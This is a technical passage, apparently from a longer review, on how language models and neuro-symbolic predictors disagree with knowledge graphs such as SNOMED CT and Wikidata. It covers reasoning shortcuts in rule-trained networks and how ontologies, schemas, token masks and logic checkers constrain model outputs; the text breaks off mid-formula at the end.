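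Specialists maintain SNOMED CT, but it also has errors. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, collected 812 missing "is a" links that medical experts had confirmed in earlier studies. By the September 2023 release, 368 of them were no longer missing. For example, the 2019 release had no link from phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein to phlebitis of the tibial vein. A model that asserted this link would have been scored as wrong against the 2019 release but right against the 2023 one. The figures do not give an error rate for SNOMED CT, because the experts reviewed pairs that automated methods had already flagged as suspicious.

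Missing links also affect medical research. A search for patients with a disease uses these links to include patients with its subtypes, so a missing link can leave out relevant patients. Hao and colleagues found that, in the records of about 7 million people, missing links significantly reduced the share of relevant patients that searches returned.

Facts about individual things can go out of date faster than classes do. In *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)*, Zhang, Reklos and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for facts and marked the answers against Wikidata. The models named Exor as the parent organisation of the carmaker Ferrari S.p.A., while Wikidata had Ferrari N.V. The researchers call Wikidata's entry outdated, because Exor matched Wikipedia and an official Ferrari report from 2021. But if Ferrari N.V. is the direct parent and Exor is an owner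 above it, Wikidata's entry is not outdated, and the two answers name different levels of ownership.

### Levels of detail and wrong nodes

Differences in specificity can make up a large share of disagreements. In *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, GPT-4o and a medical expert judged 1,401 proposed matches between clinical descriptions and ontology terms, and agreed on 1,285. GPT-4o accepted 98 matches that the expert rejected. Only 27 of these involved different diseases. In another 57, the ontology term was valid but narrower than the description. GPT-4o had been instructed to reject narrower terms, so these were still errors, though smaller ones than confusing two diseases.

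A graph may also contain two valid answers when the test accepts only one. SNOMED CT lists a common stroke scale both as an assessment scale and as an observable entity. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* explains that the answer key could contain only one of these entries, so a model that chose the other lost marks for a clinically valid answer.

Sometimes experts don't agree on any answer. *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs* (2026) gives an example from CASTON, a metal-casting ontology that put semisolid metal processing under high-pressure die casting. A system using the open model Qwen3-8B proposed semisolid casting as the parent instead. One expert replied that this part of the hierarchy was inconsistent and needed revision. The other preferred a third parent, die casting.

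Vague questions make such disagreements more common. Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, had four people judge whether one concept is essential to another in 973 pairs. All four agreed on only 22% of the pairs. When they met to discuss the rest, they first used ratings such as "critical" and "significant", but understood these words differently. They then switched to a scale of frequency, on which only "always" counted as essential. By this rule, verbal communication is essential to mentoring but written communication is not. Reaching agreement took about 50 hours, and the original judgments had an F1 score of 0.68 against the agreed ones. The result shows how much error a first round of human labels can contain, although these pairs are not "is a" links, on which people may agree more often.

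A more mechanical problem arises when the program that matches a model's text answer to a node in the graph picks the wrong node. Zhang and colleagues' first program took the top result of a Wikidata search, so when GPT-4 named mercury as part of a chemical compound, the program recorded the planet. It made such mistakes in 13 of the 21 relations tested. With one type of prompt, better matching raised GPT-4's F1 score from 0.632 to 0.661, although the model's answers had not changed.

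A node in the graph may combine two meanings. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found that "food waste" in Wikidata was classified under both physical waste and the act of wasting resources. Researchers have to decide which meaning a question about food waste refers to before they can mark the answer.

### Abstraction alignment

Boggust and colleagues developed abstraction alignment to distinguish minor disagreements from serious ones. The method adds a model's output probabilities for specific concepts to get a probability for each broader concept above them in the graph. Three metrics summarise the results over many inputs.

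Abstraction match measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up. It uses entropy, which is 0 when one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σ v log v

match = H(lower level) − H(higher level), averaged over inputs

Here v stands for the value of each node at a level, meaning its total probability. Concept co-confusion measures how often a model divides its probability between two concepts a and b:

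C(a, b) = Σ H(vₐ, v_b) / Σ H(0.5, 0.5)

Both sums run over the inputs. Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another.

The table shows these metrics for the earlier example of a model that mistakes a bird for a fish in one picture and a tree in another. Entropy is in bits.

| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
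| Bird, fish, flower, tree | 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 |
| Animal, plant | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Entropy of the four labels | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Entropy of animal and plant | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Abstraction match | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Co-confusion of bird and fish | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Top animal label beats top plant label | yes | no |

Most of the model's uncertainty about the first picture is between two animals, so the match is about twice as high as for the second. The model's subgraph preference for animals over plants is 0.5 over the two pictures.

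These scores need a baseline. Combining labels can never increase entropy, so even meaningless categories produce a positive match. For the first picture, the three ways of pairing the four labels give an average match of 0.64 bits. The co-confusion formula, as written, also gives a score of 0.53 to bird and any concept with zero probability, so a high score for one pair means little without other pairs to compare it with.

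### Images, occupations and diseases

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to an image classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes and 20 broader categories. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier's predictions fell mostly within one class or one category, and these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from pictures for which its predictions were spread across four or more separate concepts. Most of its mistakes therefore went beyond confusing similar classes, such as two species of tree.

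Some of these errors look reasonable given the graph's purpose. For one picture, the classifier divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. The graph separates fish from aquatic mammals, but the three look much alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. In another case, the classifier confused elephants with mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey. Boggust and colleagues conclude that it grouped pictures by visual features such as colour instead of biology. Changing the colours of the pictures would test this explanation. Every category in the graph must also contain exactly five classes, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Failing to learn that split is hardly a flaw in the classifier.

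The second case study used WordNet to test whether language models prefer specific or general answers. An existing benchmark, S-TEST, compares one specific answer with one general one, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of a ski resort. On locations, BERT-large preferred the specific answer 42% of the time. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the narrower answers in WordNet with all the broader ones, the figure rose to 97%. Group size may explain part of the rise, because the metric uses only the highest value and a larger group is more likely to contain it.

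Adding up probabilities also revealed correct information behind wrong answers. One model described a composer as a photographer, but its probability was spread over different kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been a confident and correct answer. The models also made clearer mistakes, such as often confusing lawyers with painters. The language model researchers who examined the results suspected that the training data caused this confusion. WordNet was also an incomplete answer key, since it leaves out many towns that a model might correctly name.

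The third case study compares the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records used to train medical models, with the World Health Organization's ICD-9 hierarchy. It does not examine a model. Two professional medical coders and two managers of the classification reviewed the codes in 3,372 records. They found many "other" and "unspecified" codes, although coders should use the most specific code that the record supports. They also found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, probably because the records come from a large hospital rather than a specialist clinic.

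A model trained on MIMIC-III could therefore depart from official ICD-9 usage by learning its training labels correctly. The experts' findings also suggest a fault in the hierarchy, because ICD-9 has many catch-all codes, and the World Health Organization made the next revision more specific. But a doctor may have used a vague code because the exact disease was unknown, so someone would have to read the notes, not just count the vague codes, to find out which were wrong.

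Abstraction alignment uses a model's output probabilities as a proxy for its internal concepts, so it cannot show whether a hierarchy exists in the activations. It also reveals little when a model is confidently correct, because almost all the probability is on one label. The two studies that involved experts had only seven between them, so the results show that the method can help people find problems, but not how often it does.

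### Language models as judges

Reviewing a graph by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to use language models to correct it. In 2024, Peng and colleagues showed the open model Mixtral 8x7B the names and descriptions of two linked Wikidata classes and asked whether the first was a subclass of the second, a superclass, equivalent, irrelevant or none of these. They then cut links, merged classes and removed redundant ones. The result, WiKC, has about 17,000 classes and no cycles. Wikidata had 4.1 million classes, but the researchers removed most of them with simple filters before using the model.

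Mixtral also made errors of its own. Wikidata wrongly listed coke plant, a type of factory, as a subclass of coke, the fuel it produces. The right answer was "none", but Mixtral invented a new class, "coke plant's product", and put coke under it. Wikidata correctly listed input device as a subclass of physical interface. Mixtral's explanation supported this, but its final answer reversed the link.

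Peng and colleagues also used Mixtral to judge the result. It approved more of WiKC's class assignments than of Wikidata's. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a model will tend to approve a hierarchy that it helped edit.

Models are more useful for finding entries that people should check. Zhao and Takeda turned the descriptions of each entity and its parents into vectors with a small language model. Their score for an entity with n parents is

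drift = (1 − cosine between the entity and the average of its parents) × log(n + 1)

They flag scores of 0.6 or more. One Japanese railway station scored 1.48, and its parents included both "railway station" and "human settlement". But mining of metal ores scored 0.68, although its parents (mining, extractive industry and industry) are all correct, just redundant. The score also depends heavily on the number of parents. An entity with two parents reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.55, while one with ten reaches it at 0.25.

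*Probing Knowledge Graph Reliability and Semantic Coherence with Language Models* (Woo and Rayz, 2026) tests whether the relations in knowledge graphs are coherent. Woo and Rayz measure whether a relation's meaning stays stable in a model's vectors when they reword it, and whether the model ranks interpretations of the relation consistently. They report both strengths and limitations in the graphs. An unstable relation may be badly defined, but the instability could also come from the model or the wording, so a person still has to check the relation.

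Using several models does not solve the problem. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested open and commercial models on 13,530 facts from three datasets with known answers. The models were not reliable enough to check real graphs. Web search results only sometimes improved their judgments, and majority votes did not consistently beat individual models. Models that learned from similar text can share a misconception, which a majority vote would then confirm.

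### Checking a sample of disagreements

Researchers can estimate how many disagreements come from model errors by having people review a random sample of them. The following procedure addresses the problems found in these studies.

1. Record the graph's version and draw a random sample of disagreements. Draw a second sample from the cases where the model and the graph agree, because both may be wrong.
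2. Check that the word and the node have the same meaning, using the node's description, parents and instances as well as its name. Set aside any case in which they don't.
3. Check whether the two answers really conflict. "Artist" and "composer" can both be true of the same person, and a "part of" link does not contradict the absence of an "is a" link.
4. Compare the graph's entry with a later release and an independent source. If the entry is wrong, follow its links upwards to find where the mistake starts.
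5. Give the remaining cases to at least two experts with written criteria, and don't tell them which answer came from the model. Allow them to conclude that both answers are acceptable or that the question has no agreed answer.
6. Where the experts reject the model's answer, ask the model again in different words to find out whether the error persists.
7. Record the cause of each case, and group the cases that share one.

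Matching a concept to the wrong node does not count as a divergence, and neither do compatible answers, because the model and the graph do not really differ on the concept. An error in the graph does produce a divergence, but the model is not at fault. Researchers can then sort the model's own errors into reversed links, blurred boundaries, wrong word senses and missing conditions.

Suppose a model disagrees with a graph on 1,000 of 10,000 questions. Reviewers check 200 of the disagreements and find that the model is wrong in 90, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval is about 38 to 52%, so the model is probably wrong in 380 to 520 of the 1,000 disagreements. If the reviewers also check 200 agreements and find that the model and the graph are both wrong in four, they can estimate another 180 errors among the other 9,000 questions. The model's estimated error rate is then 6.3%, compared with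 10% if every disagreement is counted as a model error and 4.5% if the reviewers ignore the agreements. If many of the sampled cases share a cause, as the Wikidata genes did, the confidence interval is too narrow.

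## How can a system satisfy its rules while misreading their terms?

Reviewers who check a sample of disagreements look at the concepts themselves, but developers of systems that work under rules often check only the final decision. A system can get every decision right with the wrong concepts. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for both, and the mistake shows only when a new rule treats the two differently.

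### Networks that learn concepts through rules

The theory of this problem comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review it for neuro-symbolic predictors, systems with two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an input x, such as a dashcam picture, into probabilities for combinations c of concepts. A fixed set of rules K then gives a label y, such as "stop", for each combination. The probability of a label is

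p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which K gives y

Suppose the rule is "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light". For one picture, the network gives a probability of 0.7 to "pedestrian only", 0.2 to "red light only" and 0.1 to "neither". The probability of "stop" is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Swapping the first two probabilities would give the same sum. Because annotating concepts is expensive, developers usually train only on labels for the final output, such as "stop", so training does not favor the right concept over the wrong one.

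A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding of the concepts that still produces the right labels. (Grounding is the assignment of a symbol in a rule to the things it covers.) To define it exactly, let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination the network outputs, and β(c) the label that the rules give for c. The function α is called a remapping. It is a shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

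β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

More examples of the same scenes do not help, even with unlimited data, because the shortcut already gives the right label for all of them.

### Counting the remappings

Two concepts, pedestrian and red light, make four combinations. Each of the four can map to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic remappings. Suppose the training data contain all four kinds of scene. "Neither" is the only combination that means "go", so it has to map to itself. The other three all mean "stop", and each can map to any of the three without changing a label. The number of remappings that fit every label is

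1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

One of these is the intended reading, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label contribute a factor of M^M, so ten combinations would contribute a factor of ten billion.

In a second task, during an emergency, the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian, so it may pass a red light. The table shows the correct actions and what happens if the network swaps the two concepts.

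| True scene | Normal action | Emergency action | Network's output | Emergency action with this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | neither | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | pedestrian only | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | red light only | go |
| Both | stop | stop | both | stop |

In normal driving, the swapped network makes no mistakes. In an emergency, it stops for a red light on an empty road and drives on when there is a pedestrian and no red light. Its explanations were wrong even in normal driving, since it would have given a red light as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

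Training on both tasks rules this shortcut out. Only "pedestrian only" and "both" now have the same pair of correct actions, so only they can stand in for each other, and the count falls to

1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4

The four remaining remappings all recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ in whether the network outputs a red light when there is a pedestrian, which affects neither task.

In an emergency, four of the 27 remappings that fit the first task would always lead to the right action, and eight would cause no errors except unnecessary stops at red lights. The other 15 would make the car drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian. Training may favour some remappings over others, so these counts are not probabilities.

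The count of four also holds only if the network interprets a scene the same way in both tasks. If it could detect an emergency from the picture, it might use one remapping for normal driving and another for emergencies. The emergency rule alone allows 2² × 2² = 16 remappings, so with the 27 for normal driving, 27 × 16 = 432 combinations would fit.

Trained networks do learn shortcuts. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained several predictors on pairs of handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. One standard method got 98.5% of the sums right, but its F1 score for the digits was 0.21. With labels for the digits, accuracy on the sums was almost the same (98.9%) and the F1 score was 0.99.

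### Four factors

Marconato and colleagues attribute shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the remappings the network can learn, and the loss. The driving example shows the effect of each.

| Change to the first driving task | Factor | Remappings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 |
| Add the emergency task | Rules | 4 |
| Leave out scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light | Data | 36 |
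| Use a separate network for each object | Learnable remappings | 1 |
| Require the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts | Loss | 6 |

Leaving out the scenes with both objects raises the count to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. No label then restricts the network's output for those scenes, so they can map to any of the four combinations.

Separate networks remove all the shortcuts here. If the pedestrian network receives only the part of the picture where a pedestrian might be, its output cannot depend on the traffic light. It has to output "no" when the road is empty and "yes" when a pedestrian is the only reason to stop. But someone has to supply the right part of the picture, and annotated outlines of objects are rarely available, while automatic detectors make errors. Separate processing is also not always enough. If the label records only whether two bits differ, a network that reads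 every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still predicts every label correctly.

Requiring the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts rules out any remapping that gives two kinds of scene the same concepts, because the network could not then rebuild both correctly. The three "stop" combinations can still be rearranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. Rebuilding a real street scene from a few concepts is also very difficult.

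Switching the logic software does not change these counts. The main types of predictor handle uncertain concepts differently, but they all give the same label when the concepts are certain, so they have the same deterministic shortcuts.

### Symmetries in the rules

Swapping pedestrians and red lights still satisfies the rule because the order of the terms in an "or" doesn't matter. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) covers such symmetries in general. It mostly covers one-to-one mappings, in which a network has as many outputs as there are concepts and each output is matched to a different concept.

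In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. One rule requires the first and last outputs to sum to 3, and another requires the same of the middle two. Eight mappings satisfy both rules. No rule connects the two pairs, so either pair can be 0 and 3, and the digits within each pair can trade places.

One test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts. If the rules still hold, there is a shortcut, but there can be one even if every such swap breaks a rule. Suppose three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that the second and third each be one more than the output before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy both rules. Rules that connect all the outputs therefore don't always prevent shortcuts.

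Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. No known method does either quickly for every set of rules, but their program took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks, stopping whenever it reached 10,000 shortcuts.

A person can remove shortcuts by stating what some of the outputs mean. If k + 1 mappings fit and there are r concepts, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) statements, rounded up. The eight mappings above require at least two. Stating that the first output means 0 leaves two mappings, and stating that the second means 1 leaves only the intended one.

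Real tasks can require fixing the meanings of far more outputs. For a driving benchmark with 21 outputs, the program found at least 10,000 shortcuts. Its repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs, because the rules did not let it infer any of them from the others. This test used only a few artificial scenes, so the full training data might rule out some of the shortcuts.

A network can also satisfy a rule trivially, without learning the concept the rule was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, give the example of a network that has no labelled images of the digit 6 but has the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. If the network never classifies an upside-down image as a 9, it satisfies the rule but learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.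 A report that a system broke no rules therefore means little unless it also includes how often the rules' conditions applied.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which means training on labels for the concepts as well as the decisions. In the first driving task, labelling the "pedestrian only" scenes reduces the 27 remappings to 9. Also labelling the "red light only" scenes leaves 3, and adding labels for the "both" scenes leaves only the intended one. But 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong. According to Marconato and colleagues, concept supervision prevented all shortcuts on several arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on the driving benchmark. Labels from another AI model are cheaper but add errors.

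Training on more tasks helps if they treat the confused concepts differently. Suppose a network learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Also training it to tell whether the first digit is larger rules out this reading, but 1, 4, 3 and 6 still works. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead and state that only the correct reading then fits. This is wrong because sums and products both ignore order, so a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20. Using all three tasks does leave only the correct reading. However, each extra task needs its own labels, and it may not be obvious which tasks will remove the remaining misreadings.

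Ontology axioms can do some of the same work. In Song and Hoehndorf's method, each combination of concepts c gets the weight

w(c) = exp(−β Σ λⱼvⱼ(c))

Here vⱼ(c) is 0 if c satisfies axiom j and up to 1 if c violates it. λⱼ is the axiom's importance, and β (not the label function above) scales the strength of all the axioms together. Training multiplies the network's probabilities by these weights. If βλⱼ is 1, a combination that fully violates only axiom j keeps 37% of its weight, so it becomes less likely but is still possible.

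An axiom helps only if it constrains the confused concepts differently. For example, the axiom that red and green lights are disjoint applies to red lights but not to pedestrians, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will violate it whenever a pedestrian appears under a green light. On a driving task with six concepts, Song and Hoehndorf's method had a concept F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.28 to 0.33 for other methods without concept labels. Accuracy on the driving decisions was about 77% for all of them. Even full concept labels raised the F1 only to 0.46, so many of the errors probably come from difficulty recognising the objects rather than from shortcuts.

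The improvement was larger for sums of digits, where the F1 score reached 0.50. Without a rule about the order of the two digits, the score fell to 0.26. That rule held only because of how the researchers had built the dataset. Wrong axioms can do harm. When Song and Hoehndorf added one that favoured a shortcut, the concepts shifted towards that shortcut. With strict axioms, a single error can give the correct combination a probability of zero, which is a practical risk because curated graphs such as Wikidata contain many errors.

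If some shortcuts remain, a model's output can at least show uncertainty about the concepts involved. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* describes the ideal as assigning equal probability to all combinations that the data cannot distinguish.

For a scene with only a pedestrian, this 2026 paper's ideal in the first driving task assigns probability 1/3 to each combination of pedestrian and red light that requires stopping, so each of the two concepts has probability 2/3. Adding the emergency task raises the pedestrian's probability to 1 and lowers the red light's to 1/2, correctly leaving only the red light in doubt.

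Many predictors cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because they compute the probability of each concept independently. If pedestrian and red light each had a probability of 2/3, there would be a 1/9 chance that neither was present and the car would drive on. Training penalises that, so the network tends to converge on one remapping with high confidence.

One solution, called BEARS, trains several networks that agree on the labels but differ on the concepts, then averages them. Another uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so it can represent how they depend on each other. Both need more computation, and neither is meant to correct the concepts. In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, BEARS with three networks had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.33 to 0.35 for other methods without concept labels, but its concept F1 was only 0.29. BEARS's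 uncertainty is still useful for deciding which concepts people should label first.

### Does the theory apply to pretrained language models?

The counts apply to a network that learns its concepts only through the rules and could learn any remapping. A pretrained language model meets neither condition. It learned how people use "pedestrian" and "red light" from a huge amount of text before it was given any traffic rules, so it is very unlikely to swap them. The 26 shortcuts are therefore almost no help in predicting how often such a model will go wrong. Takemura and colleagues limit their analysis to systems with explicit rules about concepts.

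One part of the theory still applies to language models. If a misreading changes no labels, checking the labels cannot reveal it, wherever the concepts came from. Suppose a language model doesn't count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian. Under the first driving rule, this error has no effect when the light is red, so tests that include only red-light scenes will miss it.

Pretrained models are likely to misread fewer terms. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pretraining works partly like concept supervision and partly like training on many tasks at once. A model that has to match millions of pictures with captions, for example, probably needs to separate colour from shape.

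Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that developers should prompt pretrained models for concepts instead of training new networks through a program. They compared the two approaches on five datasets, prompting models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trained networks were 11 to 31 percentage points more accurate on three datasets, and the prompted models were 15 and 39 points more accurate on the other two.

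The researchers looked at questions that only the trained network had answered correctly. On three datasets, it had the right concepts in 0%, 14% and 16% of these cases. In one case, it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to lead the program to the right answer. Much of the trained network's advantage on these questions therefore came from wrong concepts. But the comparison leaves out every question that the prompted model got right, so it does not show how often prompted models reach correct answers through wrong concepts.

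Marconato and colleagues cite this study as evidence that prompted language models invent concepts, but Stein and colleagues measured the problem in the trained networks. Marconato and colleagues also cite failures in pretrained models, including failure to identify basic visual concepts and limited logical consistency. These failures show that pretrained concepts can be wrong, but not that rules caused the errors.

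There is also a philosophical dispute about whether language models ground symbols at all. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports the argument that following the norms of language use is enough for grounding, and evidence that models struggle to connect words to real situations. Marconato and colleagues describe the view that concepts require bodily experience. A constraint layer depends on the narrower question of whether the model applies each term to the same cases as the people who wrote the rules do.

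Further training could make the original theory more relevant. If developers reward a language model whenever a logic checker accepts its output, the model again learns partly through the rules, and a misreading that satisfies the checker earns the same reward as a correct reading. Pretraining would still favour the usual meanings, but it would help less with terms that a company has invented or redefined. Labelled concepts, like those that AlignSAE uses to tie features to relations, would provide a separate check. If the model also writes the rules, an error in a concept and an error in a rule can cancel out, and Marconato and colleagues note that concept labels alone may then fail to recover the correct rules.

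## How do language models fail under ontologies, schemas and logic checkers?

Ontologies, schemas and logic checkers clearly improve some systems, but they still leave the model to decide what each term covers in a given text. The checker takes that decision as input and has no separate way to test it. Reasoning shortcuts probably explain few of a pretrained language model's failures. Most of the failures researchers have described come from invalid code, missing assumptions or schemas that don't fit the data, although misread concepts are harder to detect.

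### Ontologies compiled into tools

One way to enforce an ontology is to let a model edit a knowledge graph only through functions that check each edit. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) generated such functions automatically in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*. Their system reads papers about metal–organic polyhedra (cage-shaped molecules) and records how chemists made them.

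1. GPT-5 reads the ontology and writes functions that create instances of its classes and link them.
2. GPT-4.1 extracts the relevant passages from a paper.
3. GPT-4o calls the functions to add facts to the graph.
4. Each function checks the call against the ontology's classes, types and units. It either adds the fact or returns an error, and GPT-4o tries again.

For the text "heated at 120 C for 12 h", GPT-4o might give the unit as "C". The function rejects this and lists the allowed units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", and the next call succeeds.

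In steps 2 and 3, the models decide what the terms cover. The functions enforce the ontology's formal axioms, but the system turns the ontology's English comments into prompts, which deal with questions such as what counts as a synthesis step and where one ends. If GPT-4o merges two synthesis steps or attaches the 120 degrees to the wrong one, every function call can still be valid.

On 30 papers with 6,705 hand-labelled items, the system had an overall F1 score of 0.826. The table compares it with two reduced versions.

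| Version | Building units | Characterisation data | Synthesis steps | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| No constraint feedback | 0.768 | 0.788 | 0.572 | 0.724 |
| No external databases | 0.000 | 0.610 | 0.800 | 0.732 |

Feedback greatly improved results for synthesis steps but hardly helped with anything else. Without it, GPT-4o left out step numbers, split steps unnecessarily and filled fields with placeholders. Part of the gain also comes from the scoring, which uses fixed queries to retrieve each record from the graph and so can count a correct fact as missing if its record is badly formed. Zhou and colleagues compared the system only with versions of itself, so it isn't clear how much better it is than a system that checks records after extraction.

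Every chemical the system recorded was correct, but it missed 42% of the chemicals, probably because papers name the same substance in different ways. Feedback made little difference here because a function can check only the calls a model makes.

### An ontology built for the task

*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes OaK, a system in which a model also writes the ontology. The model drafts a schema of entity types and relations from a task description and training examples, and a reasoner checks the draft for contradictions. The model then fills a knowledge graph and combines basic operations, such as filtering and summing, into functions for the task. An agent attempts the examples with these functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the results and suggests repairs. After at most five rounds, the researchers freeze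 the schema and functions and test the agent on new tasks.

The agent decides what a term covers when it chooses a function and fills in its arguments. A model makes an earlier decision when it extracts entities from documents, because the functions can use only what that model put in the graph.

The researchers tested OaK on planning trips (TravelPlanner), handling customer records (CRMArenaPro) and answering questions with tools (ToolQA). The table gives the share of fully valid plans for TravelPlanner and average scores for the other two, in percent. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

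| Test | Model | ReAct | Best of four other agents | OaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| TravelPlanner | GPT-4o-mini | 4.5 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| CRMArenaPro, business customers | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 60.8 | 66.4 | 78.4 |
| CRMArenaPro, business customers | GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 49.2 | 63.9 |
| CRMArenaPro, individual customers | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 60.9 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
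| CRMArenaPro, individual customers | GPT-4o-mini | 21.3 | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| ToolQA | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| ToolQA | GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 41.6 | 59.3 |

OaK scored highest in every row, but the ontology may not explain all of its advantage. Scores fell substantially when the task functions were removed or repairs stopped after one round, and the researchers did not test a version that lacked only the schema. Advice from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, may also have helped. On TravelPlanner, OaK took longer and produced more output than several of the other agents, mainly because it builds a new graph for each query.

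During construction, an early schema caused a failure unrelated to how the model understood hotels. It listed a hotel's city, room type and price, but not its minimum stay or maximum occupancy, so the agent could pick a cheap hotel that would not accept the booking. A reasoner would not flag this schema, because leaving out a property does not create a contradiction. Adding the two fields did not solve the problem until a further repair made the hotel-search function use them.

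### Schemas and token masks

A schema or grammar can also limit what a model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over the allowed tokens u

Suppose a form has a field that accepts only "plant" or "animal", and the text describes a mushroom. Without the mask, the model gives "fungus" a probability of 0.80, "plant" 0.15 and "animal" 0.05. The mask removes "fungus" and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. This guarantees a valid label, and the choice of "plant" looks fairly confident, although the model strongly favoured an answer that the form doesn't allow.

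Because the mask works one token at a time, it can also produce a label the model would not have chosen from the list. Suppose the allowed labels are "bird" and "sea mammal", and the text is about a gull. The model might start to write "seabird", but after "sea" the mask allows only "mammal", so the gull is labelled a sea mammal.

Enforcing a format solves the problem of unreadable output. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had models extract the structure of short arguments as JSON, a common data format. About 22% of extractions failed with ordinary prompts, but almost none failed when a service enforced a JSON schema. The contents were often still wrong, and a logic solver using only these extractions classified just 74.7% of the arguments correctly.

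A schema can even make the contents worse. Qi, Ye and Feng (2026), in *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Matrix-Layout Statistical Tables*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 turn tables of countries and years into knowledge graphs. They put the schema in the prompt instead of masking tokens. They measured fact coverage, the share of known facts that the graph links correctly. The table gives the results for World Bank population figures.

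| Input | No schema | With schema |
|---|---|---|
| Raw table text | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Rows with column labels | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The raw text consisted of unlabeled values such as "CHN 1411778724 71.4". With the schema, 68.9% of types nominally matched, but the model turned population figures into separate entities with no link to a country. It produced 15,782 entities, compared with 4,548 when the rows had labels. On four of six datasets, adding the schema to raw text lowered coverage.

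The model seems to have relied on matching column names. On life expectancy data, coverage was 0 when the schema referred to "Country Code" but the table's header was "Country Name", and it rose to 1.000 when the researchers corrected the reference. In a separate test with labelled rows, misleading field descriptions had no effect, while pointing the schema to the wrong column cut coverage to 0.400. The same model with the same schema got every population fact right from labelled rows, so the fault was in how the schema fitted the input, not in a missing concept of a country or a population. An ordinary program without a language model covered at least 96% of the facts in five of seven datasets, so a developer may not need a model for such tables.

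### Translation into logic

In the third kind of constraint layer, a model translates a text into logical formulas and a solver works out what follows. The model first identifies the terms and statements, then writes each statement as a formula. To test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P, the solver looks for a situation that makes

P ∧ ¬C

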